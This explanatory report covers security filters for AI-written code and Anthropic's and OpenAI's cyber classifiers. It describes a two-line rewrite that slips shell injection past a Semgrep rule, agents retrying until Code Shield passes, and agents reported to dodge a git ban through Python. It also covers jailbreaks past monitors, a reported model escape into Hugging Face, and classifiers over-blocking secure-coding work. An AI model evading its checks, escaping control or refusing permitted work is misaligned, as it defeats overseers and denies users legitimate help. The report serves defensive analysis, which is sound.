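Some of Code Shield's rules are written for Semgrep, and one of Semgrep's public rules shows what such rules catch and miss. (Code Shield's own version may differ.) Suppose a model writes this function for a web page that tests whether a server is reachable:

```python
def ping(request):
    host = request.GET["host"]
    subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)
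```

With `shell=True`, Python passes the text to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A semicolon starts a new command there, so a visitor who enters `8.8.8.8; whoami` runs a second command on the server. Semgrep's *subprocess-shell-true* rule flags this function because it matches any `subprocess` call that contains `shell=True`, unless the command is fixed text. The safe version is `subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", host])`, which passes the visitor's input to `ping` as a single argument.

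The same rule also flags this harmless loop, which lists the programs using two network ports:

```python
for port in [80, 443]:
    subprocess.run(f"lsof -i :{port}", shell=True)
```

The exception for fixed text doesn't apply because the command varies. But it varies only between two numbers that the programmer chose and that no outsider can change.

The rule misses the original flaw if the model spreads it over two lines:

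```python
    options = {"shell": True}
    subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, **options)
```

This runs as before, but the call no longer contains `shell=True`. A rule that follows data through the program can do better in both cases. Semgrep's *subprocess-injection* rule, written for the Django web framework, traces text from a visitor's request to any `subprocess` call. It should flag the two-line version but not the loop over ports. But it traces only text from Django requests, so it would miss the same flaw in a program that read the host name from a configuration file.

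### Agents that retry until the filter passes

A coding agent can revise code that a filter has blocked and try again. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes an agent building a feature that lets users search by email domain. The agent copies a popular but unsafe database query from the web, Code Shield rejects it, and the agent rewrites the query until Code Shield accepts it. Code Shield misses about a fifth of insecure programs, so this process can't guarantee that unsafe code never gets in, contrary to Meta's conclusion.

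Retrying also gives the agent more chances to happen to write a version that the rules miss, like the two-line one above. Using an analyser as a training reward creates a similar pressure towards code that the analyser misses. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) mentions reports of agents that got round a ban on the `git` command by calling git's functions from a Python script.

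### Repairing code with old warnings

Some filters repair the code instead of blocking it. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2026), in *Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision*, present SOSECURE, which gives the model warnings that programmers have posted on Stack Overflow. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers collect answers and comments that mention security problems, keeping those where the answer or a comment has at least one upvote.
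2. For each new program, the system retrieves the five answers whose code shares the most distinctive words with it, along with their comments.
3. The model reads its program alongside these discussions and either revises it or leaves it alone.

Matching by exact words worked better than matching by meaning, because many warnings concern one specific term, such as `shell=True` or `pickle.loads`.

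Mukherjee and Hellendoorn tested SOSECURE with GPT-4 on code that CodeQL or Bandit had flagged. The table shows how often the original finding disappeared. SALLM and LLMSecEval are collections of security-sensitive tasks, and the LMSys programs come from real chatbot conversations.

| Programs | No security advice | Name of the weakness only | SOSECURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLM (Python) | 49.1% | 58.5% | 71.7% |
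| LLMSecEval (Python) | 56.5% | 69.6% | 91.3% |
| LLMSecEval (C) | 53.3% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| LMSys (Python) | 37.5% | 45.8% | 96.7% |

The analysers found no new flaws in any of the revised programs. On the LMSys programs, asking GPT-4 to revise its code without the discussions fixed only 41.2%, so the retrieved warnings accounted for most of the improvement there. The C result is much weaker than it looks. GPT-4 left 72.5% of the 40 C programs unchanged, which is consistent with it repairing 11 of the 15 flagged programs, compared with 9 when it received only the name of the weakness.

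SOSECURE's best results may partly reflect how it finds its warnings. It retrieves discussions that contain the same function names as the program, and the analysers often search for those names too. If the model removes the name, the analyser no longer reports that problem, whether or not the program is safer. In one example, the task was to run any command that a visitor to a web page sends. SOSECURE retrieved a warning about `shell=True` and the model removed that argument, but a program that does what the task asks will still run whatever command the visitor chooses.

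One program stored user input in Python's `pickle` format, which can let an attacker run code when the program reads the data back. The retrieved discussion warned only about running code dynamically on the web, but GPT-4 still switched to the safer JSON format. It hadn't done so without the discussion. Outdated advice can lead to incomplete repairs, as happened when some discussions about encrypted connections recommended protocol versions that are now obsolete.

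The evidence is weakest on whether the repaired programs still work. Most of the test programs came without functional tests, so Mukherjee and Hellendoorn read ten revised programs from each dataset, 30 in all, and found nothing broken. Dai and colleagues' tests of earlier methods showed that a model can easily pass an analyser's checks by deleting the risky feature, and a reading of 30 programs could miss a fair number of such deletions.

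### Insecure preferences in an assistant's memory

Some assistants save facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. If a developer turns off a security check while debugging and tells the assistant to remember that choice, the assistant may later leave the check out of code meant for real use. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok on 194 tasks in five languages. For each task, they first stored a matching preference, such as using an outdated hash function "for ease of debugging".

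The stored preferences raised the rate of vulnerable code by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and language. Each preference matched the task that followed it, so a typical stored preference would affect far fewer programs. The effect was hard to notice. ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in only 2.3% of its Python answers, and only 27.6% of its vulnerable programs came with a security warning, compared with 67.4% when the researchers put the same preference in the prompt instead. Adding up to 14 harmless preferences to ChatGPT's memory didn't weaken the effect.

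The researchers tried three remedies on 57 cases where ChatGPT or Gemini wrote vulnerable code only because of the stored preference. The first added the sentence "Please consider potential security risks and write the implementation securely" to the prompt, and the second added it to the memory. The third was a filter that used a language model to judge whether a preference could lead to insecure code, and blocked it from being stored if so. The table averages results for one, two and three attempts per task. A task counts as vulnerable if any attempt was vulnerable, and as working if any attempt passed the functional tests.

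| Remedy | ChatGPT: vulnerable | ChatGPT: working | Gemini: vulnerable | Gemini: working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 77.8% | 53.8% | 75.4% |
| Sentence in the prompt | 29.0% | 61.9% | 20.2% | 69.4% |
| Sentence in the memory | 21.8% | 65.5% | 34.1% | 76.6% |
| Filter on the memory | 0% | 77.4% | 0% | 76.2% |

ChatGPT's score for working code fell by 12 to 16 points when the sentence was added. In one case, the model followed the sentence by writing a program that accepted only software packages on a list the model had made up, so the program rejected valid requests. Gemini's score fell by 6 points when the sentence was in the prompt, but did not fall when it was in the memory.

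The filter caught all 57 risky preferences. It took an average of 1.53 seconds per preference with GPT-4o and 2.90 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This delay hardly matters because the filter runs only once, when the assistant saves the preference. The 0% rate of insecure code follows from the choice of cases, since the assistants had written safe code for all of them without the preference.

A filter that rejected every preference would also have caught all 57. This filter's false positive rate is unknown because Yuchen Chen and colleagues didn't run it on the 15 harmless preferences they had written for the dilution test, such as a rule for naming variables. Testing it on harmless preferences would show whether it is ready to use. The approach looks promising because a preference is much shorter and easier to judge than a program.

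### Harmless requests and malicious addresses

In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a script to buy tokens on a cryptocurrency trading platform. The platform had no official interface for such scripts, and ChatGPT's code used a web service that scammers had set up to look like one. The script sent the service the private key to his wallet, which gives full control of the wallet's money. He lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes of running the script. The scammers had posted instructions for their service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust.

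In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was an isolated case. They took scam sites from two public blocklists and kept 28,570 pages that they could still read. Language models wrote coding requests based on what each page offered. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, wrote code for about 265,000 of these requests. The researchers looked up every web address in the code in three commercial databases of malicious sites. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained an address that at least one database listed.

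For a harder test, the researchers selected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to include a malicious address. Three of the researchers had checked that each was an ordinary request for code. About half concerned cryptocurrency, and the rest covered subjects such as online shops and collecting data from websites. In 342 of the requests, the developer names a scam site but gives no sign of knowing what it is. The other 1,035 mention no scam site.

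The table shows how seven production models released in 2025 responded to the 1,377 requests.

| Model | Malicious address, all requests | Malicious address, completed programs | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 22.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 24.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 37.8% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.3% | 0.1% |
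| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 0.9% |

These rates don't predict how often a developer will encounter a scam address, because the researchers chose requests that had fooled other models. Even the 4.24% comes from requests modelled on scam pages. But the results do show that the problem isn't limited to one company's model. The four original models had 2,029 malicious domains in common, probably because their developers collected training text from the same public web.

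Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in large part because it refused too often. It refused 37% of the requests that mention no scam site, when it should have written working code with a safe address. On the 637 requests that all seven models completed, it was not statistically significantly better than GPT-5.

An intent classifier can't solve this problem because the code steals from these developers even when the classifier correctly judges them to be honest. A rule for insecure syntax also fails, because a line such as `requests.post(address, json=data)` has the same form whether the address belongs to a bank or a thief. An expert might notice a program that sends a private key to anyone, since no honest service asks for one, but a request for shop prices contains no such clue. The evidence that such code is harmful comes from what is known about the site it contacts.

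### What guardrails and address checks catch

The researchers ran three general safety classifiers on the programs with malicious addresses. Nvidia's Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 flagged between 0% and 0.7% of each model's malicious programs, even though the researchers added "use of scam API/website" to its list of harms. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 programs. Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%, or 15% when given the request and the program together, but it also flagged 6.4% of the harmless requests. These classifiers assess only the text they are given and don't look up addresses, so they had little information for recognizing a malicious one.

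Giving GPT-4o a web search tool helped more. The researchers told it to check every address in its code and to return a warning instead of code if any address was unsafe. The share of requests that produced a malicious address fell from 50.0% to 29.4%. In the remaining cases, GPT-4o sometimes used an address after the search found nothing about it, or found only a page that didn't identify the site as a scam. Scammers who can plant convincing instructions on trusted sites can presumably influence search results too.

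Zhiyang Chen and colleagues recommend a simpler check that extracts the addresses from finished code and looks them up in databases of malicious sites before the user sees the code. They knew of no production model that did this. The check would score perfectly on their own test, because the test used the same databases to label addresses as malicious. In practice, its value depends on how quickly the databases list new scams. The models produced 1,105 malicious domains that weren't in the original blocklists, and the service that took the man's money was still running in August 2025 under an almost identical name. A database can also list a legitimate site that hackers had temporarily taken over.

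A company can partly make up for delays in listing malicious domains by checking for imitations of real ones. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, uses a language model to look for malicious changes to its own code. Before a change reaches the model, a simpler program extracts every domain and compares it with a list of likely misspellings of Datadog's real domains. This can expose a fake that no database has listed yet, but only if it imitates one of Datadog's domains. A stricter filter could require the developer to confirm any address that they hadn't supplied and the project didn't already use. This would also cover new scams with original names, but developers would have to confirm many more addresses.

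### Warning, blocking or repairing

The harm from a false positive depends on what the filter does next. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, 20 of them insecure, the analyser raised 30 flags and 14 were wrong. If the filter only warns, the developer has 30 messages to read. If it blocks flagged programs, it holds back 14 secure ones. If it has a model repair all 30, it adds 30 model calls and may break some of the programs, including secure ones.

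Warnings are the mildest response, but they work only if people read them. Developers who see many false warnings may start to dismiss all of them, which is called *alert fatigue*. None of the studies in this section measured it. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* cites the closest evidence, a study of more than 33,000 code changes written by agents. That study found that proper review takes growing human effort, especially for security, and reviewers with more to check have less time for false warnings. The man who lost his money had spent several rounds fixing errors in the script without questioning the address, so a general reminder to review the code would probably not have saved him. A warning that the script was about to send his private key to an unknown site might have stopped him from running it.

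Blocking makes most sense when a flag is very likely to be right and the developer loses little if it's wrong. An address listed as a scam is a good example, because the filter can remove it and keep the rest of the program. Blocking every use of `shell=True` would be harder to justify, because a rule can easily flag a harmless loop.

Automatic repair suits flaws with a standard fix, such as replacing `yaml.load` with `yaml.safe_load`, and the developer does not need to know the fix. Developers can see when a tool warns them or blocks code, but they may not notice when a repair removes a feature, because the repair can appear to have worked. A product that repairs code should therefore show the developer what changed and rerun the project's tests.

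## How Anthropic and OpenAI filter cyber requests

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models to refuse requests for cyberattacks, and both run classifiers that monitor the conversation. When a classifier flags a request, the companies often send it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Security workers who verify their identity can apply for fewer restrictions. The companies differ most on *penetration testing*, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic blocks it by default in its strongest public models. In early 2026, OpenAI allowed it for any logged-in user of its coding model and asked for identification only from accounts that did a lot of it.

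### Anthropic's four kinds of request

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 without them, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that secure critical software. The classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during the conversation. They work alongside refusal training, limits on who can use a model, and later searches for patterns of misuse.

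In July, Anthropic published a list of what it wants Fable 5's classifiers to block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, phishing that delivers malware, tampering with logs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
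| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, incident response, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow |

Defenders use some of the prohibited techniques too, but Anthropic judges that attackers gain far more from them. Whether high-risk dual-use work is criminal or legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, which a classifier can't determine from the text.

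The rule on finding flaws depends on what other companies' models can do, so it should loosen as those models improve. But it is hard to apply to a single request to search a program, because nobody knows in advance whether Fable will find a flaw that is easy to find or one that only Fable could find.

### The safety margin

Classifiers make most of their mistakes on borderline requests, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls these requests the *safety margin*, and can widen or narrow the margin by moving the classifiers' threshold.

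The margin also makes *jailbreaks*, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, less useful. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin, that behaviour is more likely to be something harmless that Anthropic was blocking only as a precaution.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. The company expected this to frustrate users but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available without releasing its hacking skills. It also had little experience to rely on. In an earlier post about Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. In the month before launch, it doubled the staff working on the problem.

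Anthropic reported that outside bug hunters spent over 1,000 hours before the launch without finding a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, made progress towards one in a short test. Another outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. That test didn't cover attacks that build up over several messages, which have been harder for other detectors to catch.

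### A jailbreak that led to more false positives

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

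Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws as Fable, and all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a weaker model, so in this case honest developers bore most of the burden of the fix. But the company could hardly leave the gap open when a government had just withdrawn its product over it.

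### What happens to a flagged request

When the classifiers flag a cyber request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains the process in more detail for two related models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5:

1. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories as well as the user's message.
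2. If they flag a cyber request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and a label shows which model wrote the answer.
3. The conversation stays with Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. The classifiers may then flag it again, because the original request is still part of the conversation.
4. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may block the request too.

Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case the conversation pauses. Companies that build on Claude through its API have to set up rerouting themselves, and until they do, flagged requests stop.

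Rerouting is usually better for an honest user than a refusal. If a developer needs to fix a known flaw, Opus 4.8 may do it as well as the stronger model. But one false positive can affect the rest of a long session. Because the classifiers also read files, a worker who opens the log of a break-in could lose the stronger model without typing anything suspicious. Attackers have also planted text in malware to make AI analysis tools refuse to examine it.

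Anthropic also looks for misuse after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may have been harmful, how urgently a person should review it, and whether it refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

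These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so an attack that both missed wouldn't count against the method. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse since June that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. It assesses each answer too late to withhold it, but it can help the company find the accounts responsible.

### OpenAI's path from malware monitors to rerouting

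OpenAI's system grew out of a simpler one for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes the safeguards in place when Codex launched in May 2025. OpenAI generated examples of malware-related requests, code and working environments, and trained the model to refuse some requests and give only background or defensive help with others. The model refused 97% of the requests in a large machine-written test and 98% in a smaller one compiled by OpenAI's policy experts. The addendum doesn't give a refusal rate for harmless coding requests, so these figures don't show how much over-refusal the training caused.

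OpenAI supplemented the training with two monitors. One was a language model prompted to detect attempts to produce malware, and the other checked for any task that broke OpenAI's rules, such as building a website to sell illegal drugs. Codex also had no internet access while it worked, so it couldn't attack anyone with a program it wrote.

By February 2026, OpenAI thought its models might be much more dangerous. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first that it treated as having "High" cyber capability, meaning that the model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious vulnerabilities. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model could do this, but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) divides cyber requests into three groups that resemble Anthropic's:

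- **Low-risk dual use**, such as educational requests that could also help an attacker. The model helps fully.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as complex exploits or large-scale scanning. The model gives as much help as it can without the most dangerous details.
- **Harmful actions**, such as working malware or stealing passwords from someone else's system. The model refuses.

A two-stage monitor checks this behaviour while the model works. A fast classifier first decides whether the text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns it to one of the groups. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity text, and any text it misses never reaches the reasoning model.

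The table shows how the second stage performed on examples that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, including successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high and low risk.

| Text checked | Dangerous examples caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three-quarters of the flags on responses were therefore wrong. OpenAI accepted this because it would rather stop some low-risk work than miss dangerous work. Most real requests are easier to judge than these, which should make the flags more accurate in daily use, but dangerous requests are also rarer, which should raise the share of flags that are wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that so many false positives can slow its staff's search for real attackers.

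Testers also found ways past the monitor. One group, hired to break it, spent 1,375 hours and found six universal jailbreaks. Another spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous text the monitor missed and found 132 cases. The UK AISI took about ten hours to develop a single message that worked on 77.8% of a set of prohibited tasks, given up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because someone who gets past the monitor once can still attract attention later. An attacker who needs dozens of attempts would leave more evidence to detect.

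### Penalties for accounts

OpenAI keeps a record of suspicious activity for each account and can issue a warning, restrict access or ban the user. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also reroutes high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2.

At first, these checks applied mainly to whole accounts, and affected users had to join a verification programme to get GPT-5.3-Codex back. A developer whose security work looked suspicious could therefore lose the better model for unrelated tasks too. OpenAI wrote that it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. Initially, users saw notices about rerouting only in a test version of the Codex command-line tool, though OpenAI expected to add them to its other products within days.

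Judging accounts has an advantage that partly offsets this, because an account's full record may reveal an attack split into harmless-looking requests. OpenAI still lists such splitting among its remaining risks.

### The rules for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Claude Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model, with cyber and biology safeguards in the public version, as with Fable 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks requests for penetration testing and exploit writing and sends them to Opus 4.8.

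In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with the new version than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, because only that mix gives an overall drop of 55%. If the safeguards are as robust as before, as Anthropic says, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. The figures don't show whether security workers or ordinary programmers benefited more.

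The rules may have tightened again since then. *Anthropic expands safeguards for Claude models to prevent cyber attacks* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reports that Anthropic expanded the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 on 8 December. The article doesn't explain which requests this affects, so the 60% reduction may no longer hold.

The current rules for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, are unclear. The system card and the *Cyber Safety* page both describe GPT-5.3-Codex and don't establish whether Astra uses the same categories, which model receives its rerouted requests or when users must verify their identity.

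### What "under 5% of sessions" measures

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. SecurityBrief US quotes a security practitioner who took this for a false positive rate of roughly 5%. But a false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that trigger the safeguards, while Anthropic's figure is a share of all sessions, including any with harmful requests.

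The figure includes correct flags as well as mistakes, and it covers three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a rival model. It is measured per session, so one flag in a session of 200 messages counts the same as a flag on every message. Nearly all sessions are presumably harmless, so the figure does limit the average rate of mistaken flags to about 5% of harmless sessions.

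That average says very little about people who work in security. Suppose 2% of a million sessions involve security work, and the classifiers flag 60% of those but only 2% of the rest:

| Sessions | Total | With a flag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security work | 20,000 | 12,000 | 60% |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 19,600 | 2% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 3.2% |

Anthropic's figure would be true in this example even though security workers lost the stronger model in most of their sessions. The numbers are invented, but real rates vary greatly with the kind of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes outside organisations that tried to evaluate Fable 5. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%.

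Even an actual false positive rate would leave out part of the burden on honest users. Anthropic intends to block a penetration tester's request even when the client has authorised the work, so it wouldn't have to count that block as an error. A more useful figure would be the share of verified defenders' requests that Fable 5.2 blocks or reroutes, separated by type of work.

### What defenders report

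Complaints began soon after Fable 5's launch. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, wrote, according to SC Media, that the model rejected anything even loosely connected to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, told TechCrunch that even asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. The practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US found that routine terms such as "CVE", the label for entries in a public list of known vulnerabilities, often triggered them too.

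These are individual reports, and people who had no trouble had little reason to post. But the reports fit what Anthropic has published. Anthropic lists secure coding among the requests its classifiers should allow, so these blocks were errors under its own policy. The blocks affect developers who only want to fix their own products, as well as security specialists.

Anthropic's billing rules for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also suggest that its cyber classifiers wrongly flagged requests more often than its classifiers for some other subjects. When classifiers stop a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for it if the subject is biology, copying Claude's abilities, or the development of advanced language models. It doesn't charge for cyber requests stopped at the same point. Anthropic says it charges in those three categories because their false positive rates were the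 lowest as of September 2026.

Refusals can do more harm during an attack. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's Talos security group on 25 August, Bianco (2026) argues that a refusal forces an analyst to work by hand when time is short, for example when a model won't untangle deliberately confusing malware code. The argument rests on one detailed case. In July 2026, by this account, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model then refused to help investigate, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

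Bianco retells another company's experience and gives no refusal rates from Talos's own work. The case shows how a refusal can cause harm in an emergency, but not how often this happens. Bianco recommends that security teams measure their own refusal rates and keep another model ready, which is sensible whatever the rate is.

### Verification programmes

Both companies respond to such complaints mainly by giving vetted users wider access. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals verify their identity online, and companies can request access for a whole team. The programme covers penetration testing, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and analysing malware. OpenAI still monitors members, who can lose access if they often ask for help with harmful actions.

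Anthropic moved more slowly with its strongest model. On 21 August, it made Mythos 5 available inside Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. On 6 October, it merged Project Glasswing and an older scheme into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which lets security teams apply for Mythos directly.

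The programme has three levels, and each higher level removes more restrictions in return for stricter checks. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives the conditions:

- **Defense Access** covers security monitoring, incident response and malware analysis. Individual researchers can apply.
- **Red Team Access** covers penetration testing and simulated attacks. Only organisations can apply.
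- **Specialized Access** is the third level.

Defense Access covers several kinds of work that Anthropic's July list classed as benign. Nobody would need verification for that work if the public models handled it reliably. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models block "most cyber work" and that the company is still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding.

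Anthropic has also loosened some filters for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions with Fable 5.1 in September, before the larger reduction in November. Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier separately.

### Delay, identity checks and stored data

Verification helps only defenders who have it before they need it. For example, a hospital that discovers a break-in at midnight can't wait for its application to be approved. Most defenders also had to wait almost four months between the release of Mythos 5 and the October programme. An attacker with an equally capable model could have used that time to look for flaws that those defenders couldn't yet search for with Mythos.

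Identity checks also exclude some honest people. A researcher who works alone can't get Red Team Access, however good their record at finding bugs. The checks can also miss dishonest users. OpenAI's list of remaining risks includes failures by its identity-checking supplier and banned users who return under new names. According to the Korean summary, Defense Access users have until 15 December 2026 to adopt a login method that resists phishing and to stop using API keys, the passwords that let one program call another. This is reasonable protection against stolen accounts, but teams may have to rebuild software that calls Claude automatically.

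A broader objection, made in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), is that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that customers depend on safeguards they don't operate. The suspension in June showed the extent of this dependence, because every user lost both models for over two weeks and no customer could do anything about it.

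Users also give up some privacy in return for access. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength for 30 days, even for business customers. It promises to record every time a person looks at this data, to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train models on it. The Cyber Verification Program also requires members to accept data retention. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without filters.

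Anthropic needs some stored data to detect attacks spread over many requests, and also uses it to find false positives. But a security team's prompts can contain a client's unfixed vulnerabilities, which the client most wants to keep private. Some of the organisations evaluating Fable 5 withheld their own test prompts because of the policy. For work under a strict confidentiality agreement, a defender may have to use a weaker model or one that runs on their own machines.

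### Attackers and open models

Bianco argues that filters mainly burden defenders because attackers can avoid them. Attackers can use an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and remove any refusal training that remains. Bianco adds that after companies banned state-backed attackers, those attackers moved to models on their own machines.

The Amazon case supports this for routine work. Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so blocking Fable took nothing away from an attacker who could use Kimi. Anthropic accepts the principle by allowing Fable to find flaws that other models can find. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks also gives zero to any that unlock only what attackers can already do with existing tools. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in 2021, before anyone else would have been severe,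 but one that finds it today would score zero because every scanner detects it.

The claim is weaker for tasks that only the best models can do. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model it tried. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox maker Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic or its customers, and the first comparison includes no open model. Still, it suggests that Mythos would give attackers abilities they can't yet get from a model they can download.

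Attackers' choice of model is also evidence against the claim. Zhang and colleagues describe a campaign in late 2025 in which suspected state-backed attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations. By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminal groups and activists running similar campaigns with AI. The 2025 attackers probably faced no blocking filter, since even the later Opus 4.6 had none for cyber requests. But they risked being detected and banned, which they could have avoided by using an open model. Claude was either better for the job or easier to use, so losing access to it would have made their attacks harder.

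Bianco's argument is partly weakened by the fact that defenders can use open models too. If open models have closed most of the gap, as Bianco believes, a defender who meets a refusal can switch to one and lose little quality, although many organisations lack the staff or hardware to have one ready. If the gap is still wide, defenders lose more by switching, but the filters also keep more capability from attackers.

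The claim therefore seems right only for ordinary security work, where a wide safety margin stops honest users and barely slows attackers. In the most advanced work, which is finding and exploiting flaws that other models miss, a filter can delay attackers until open models catch up. Defenders benefit from that delay only if they can use the stronger model to find and fix the flaws first, and in 2026 most of them had to wait until at least late August to use Mythos at all.
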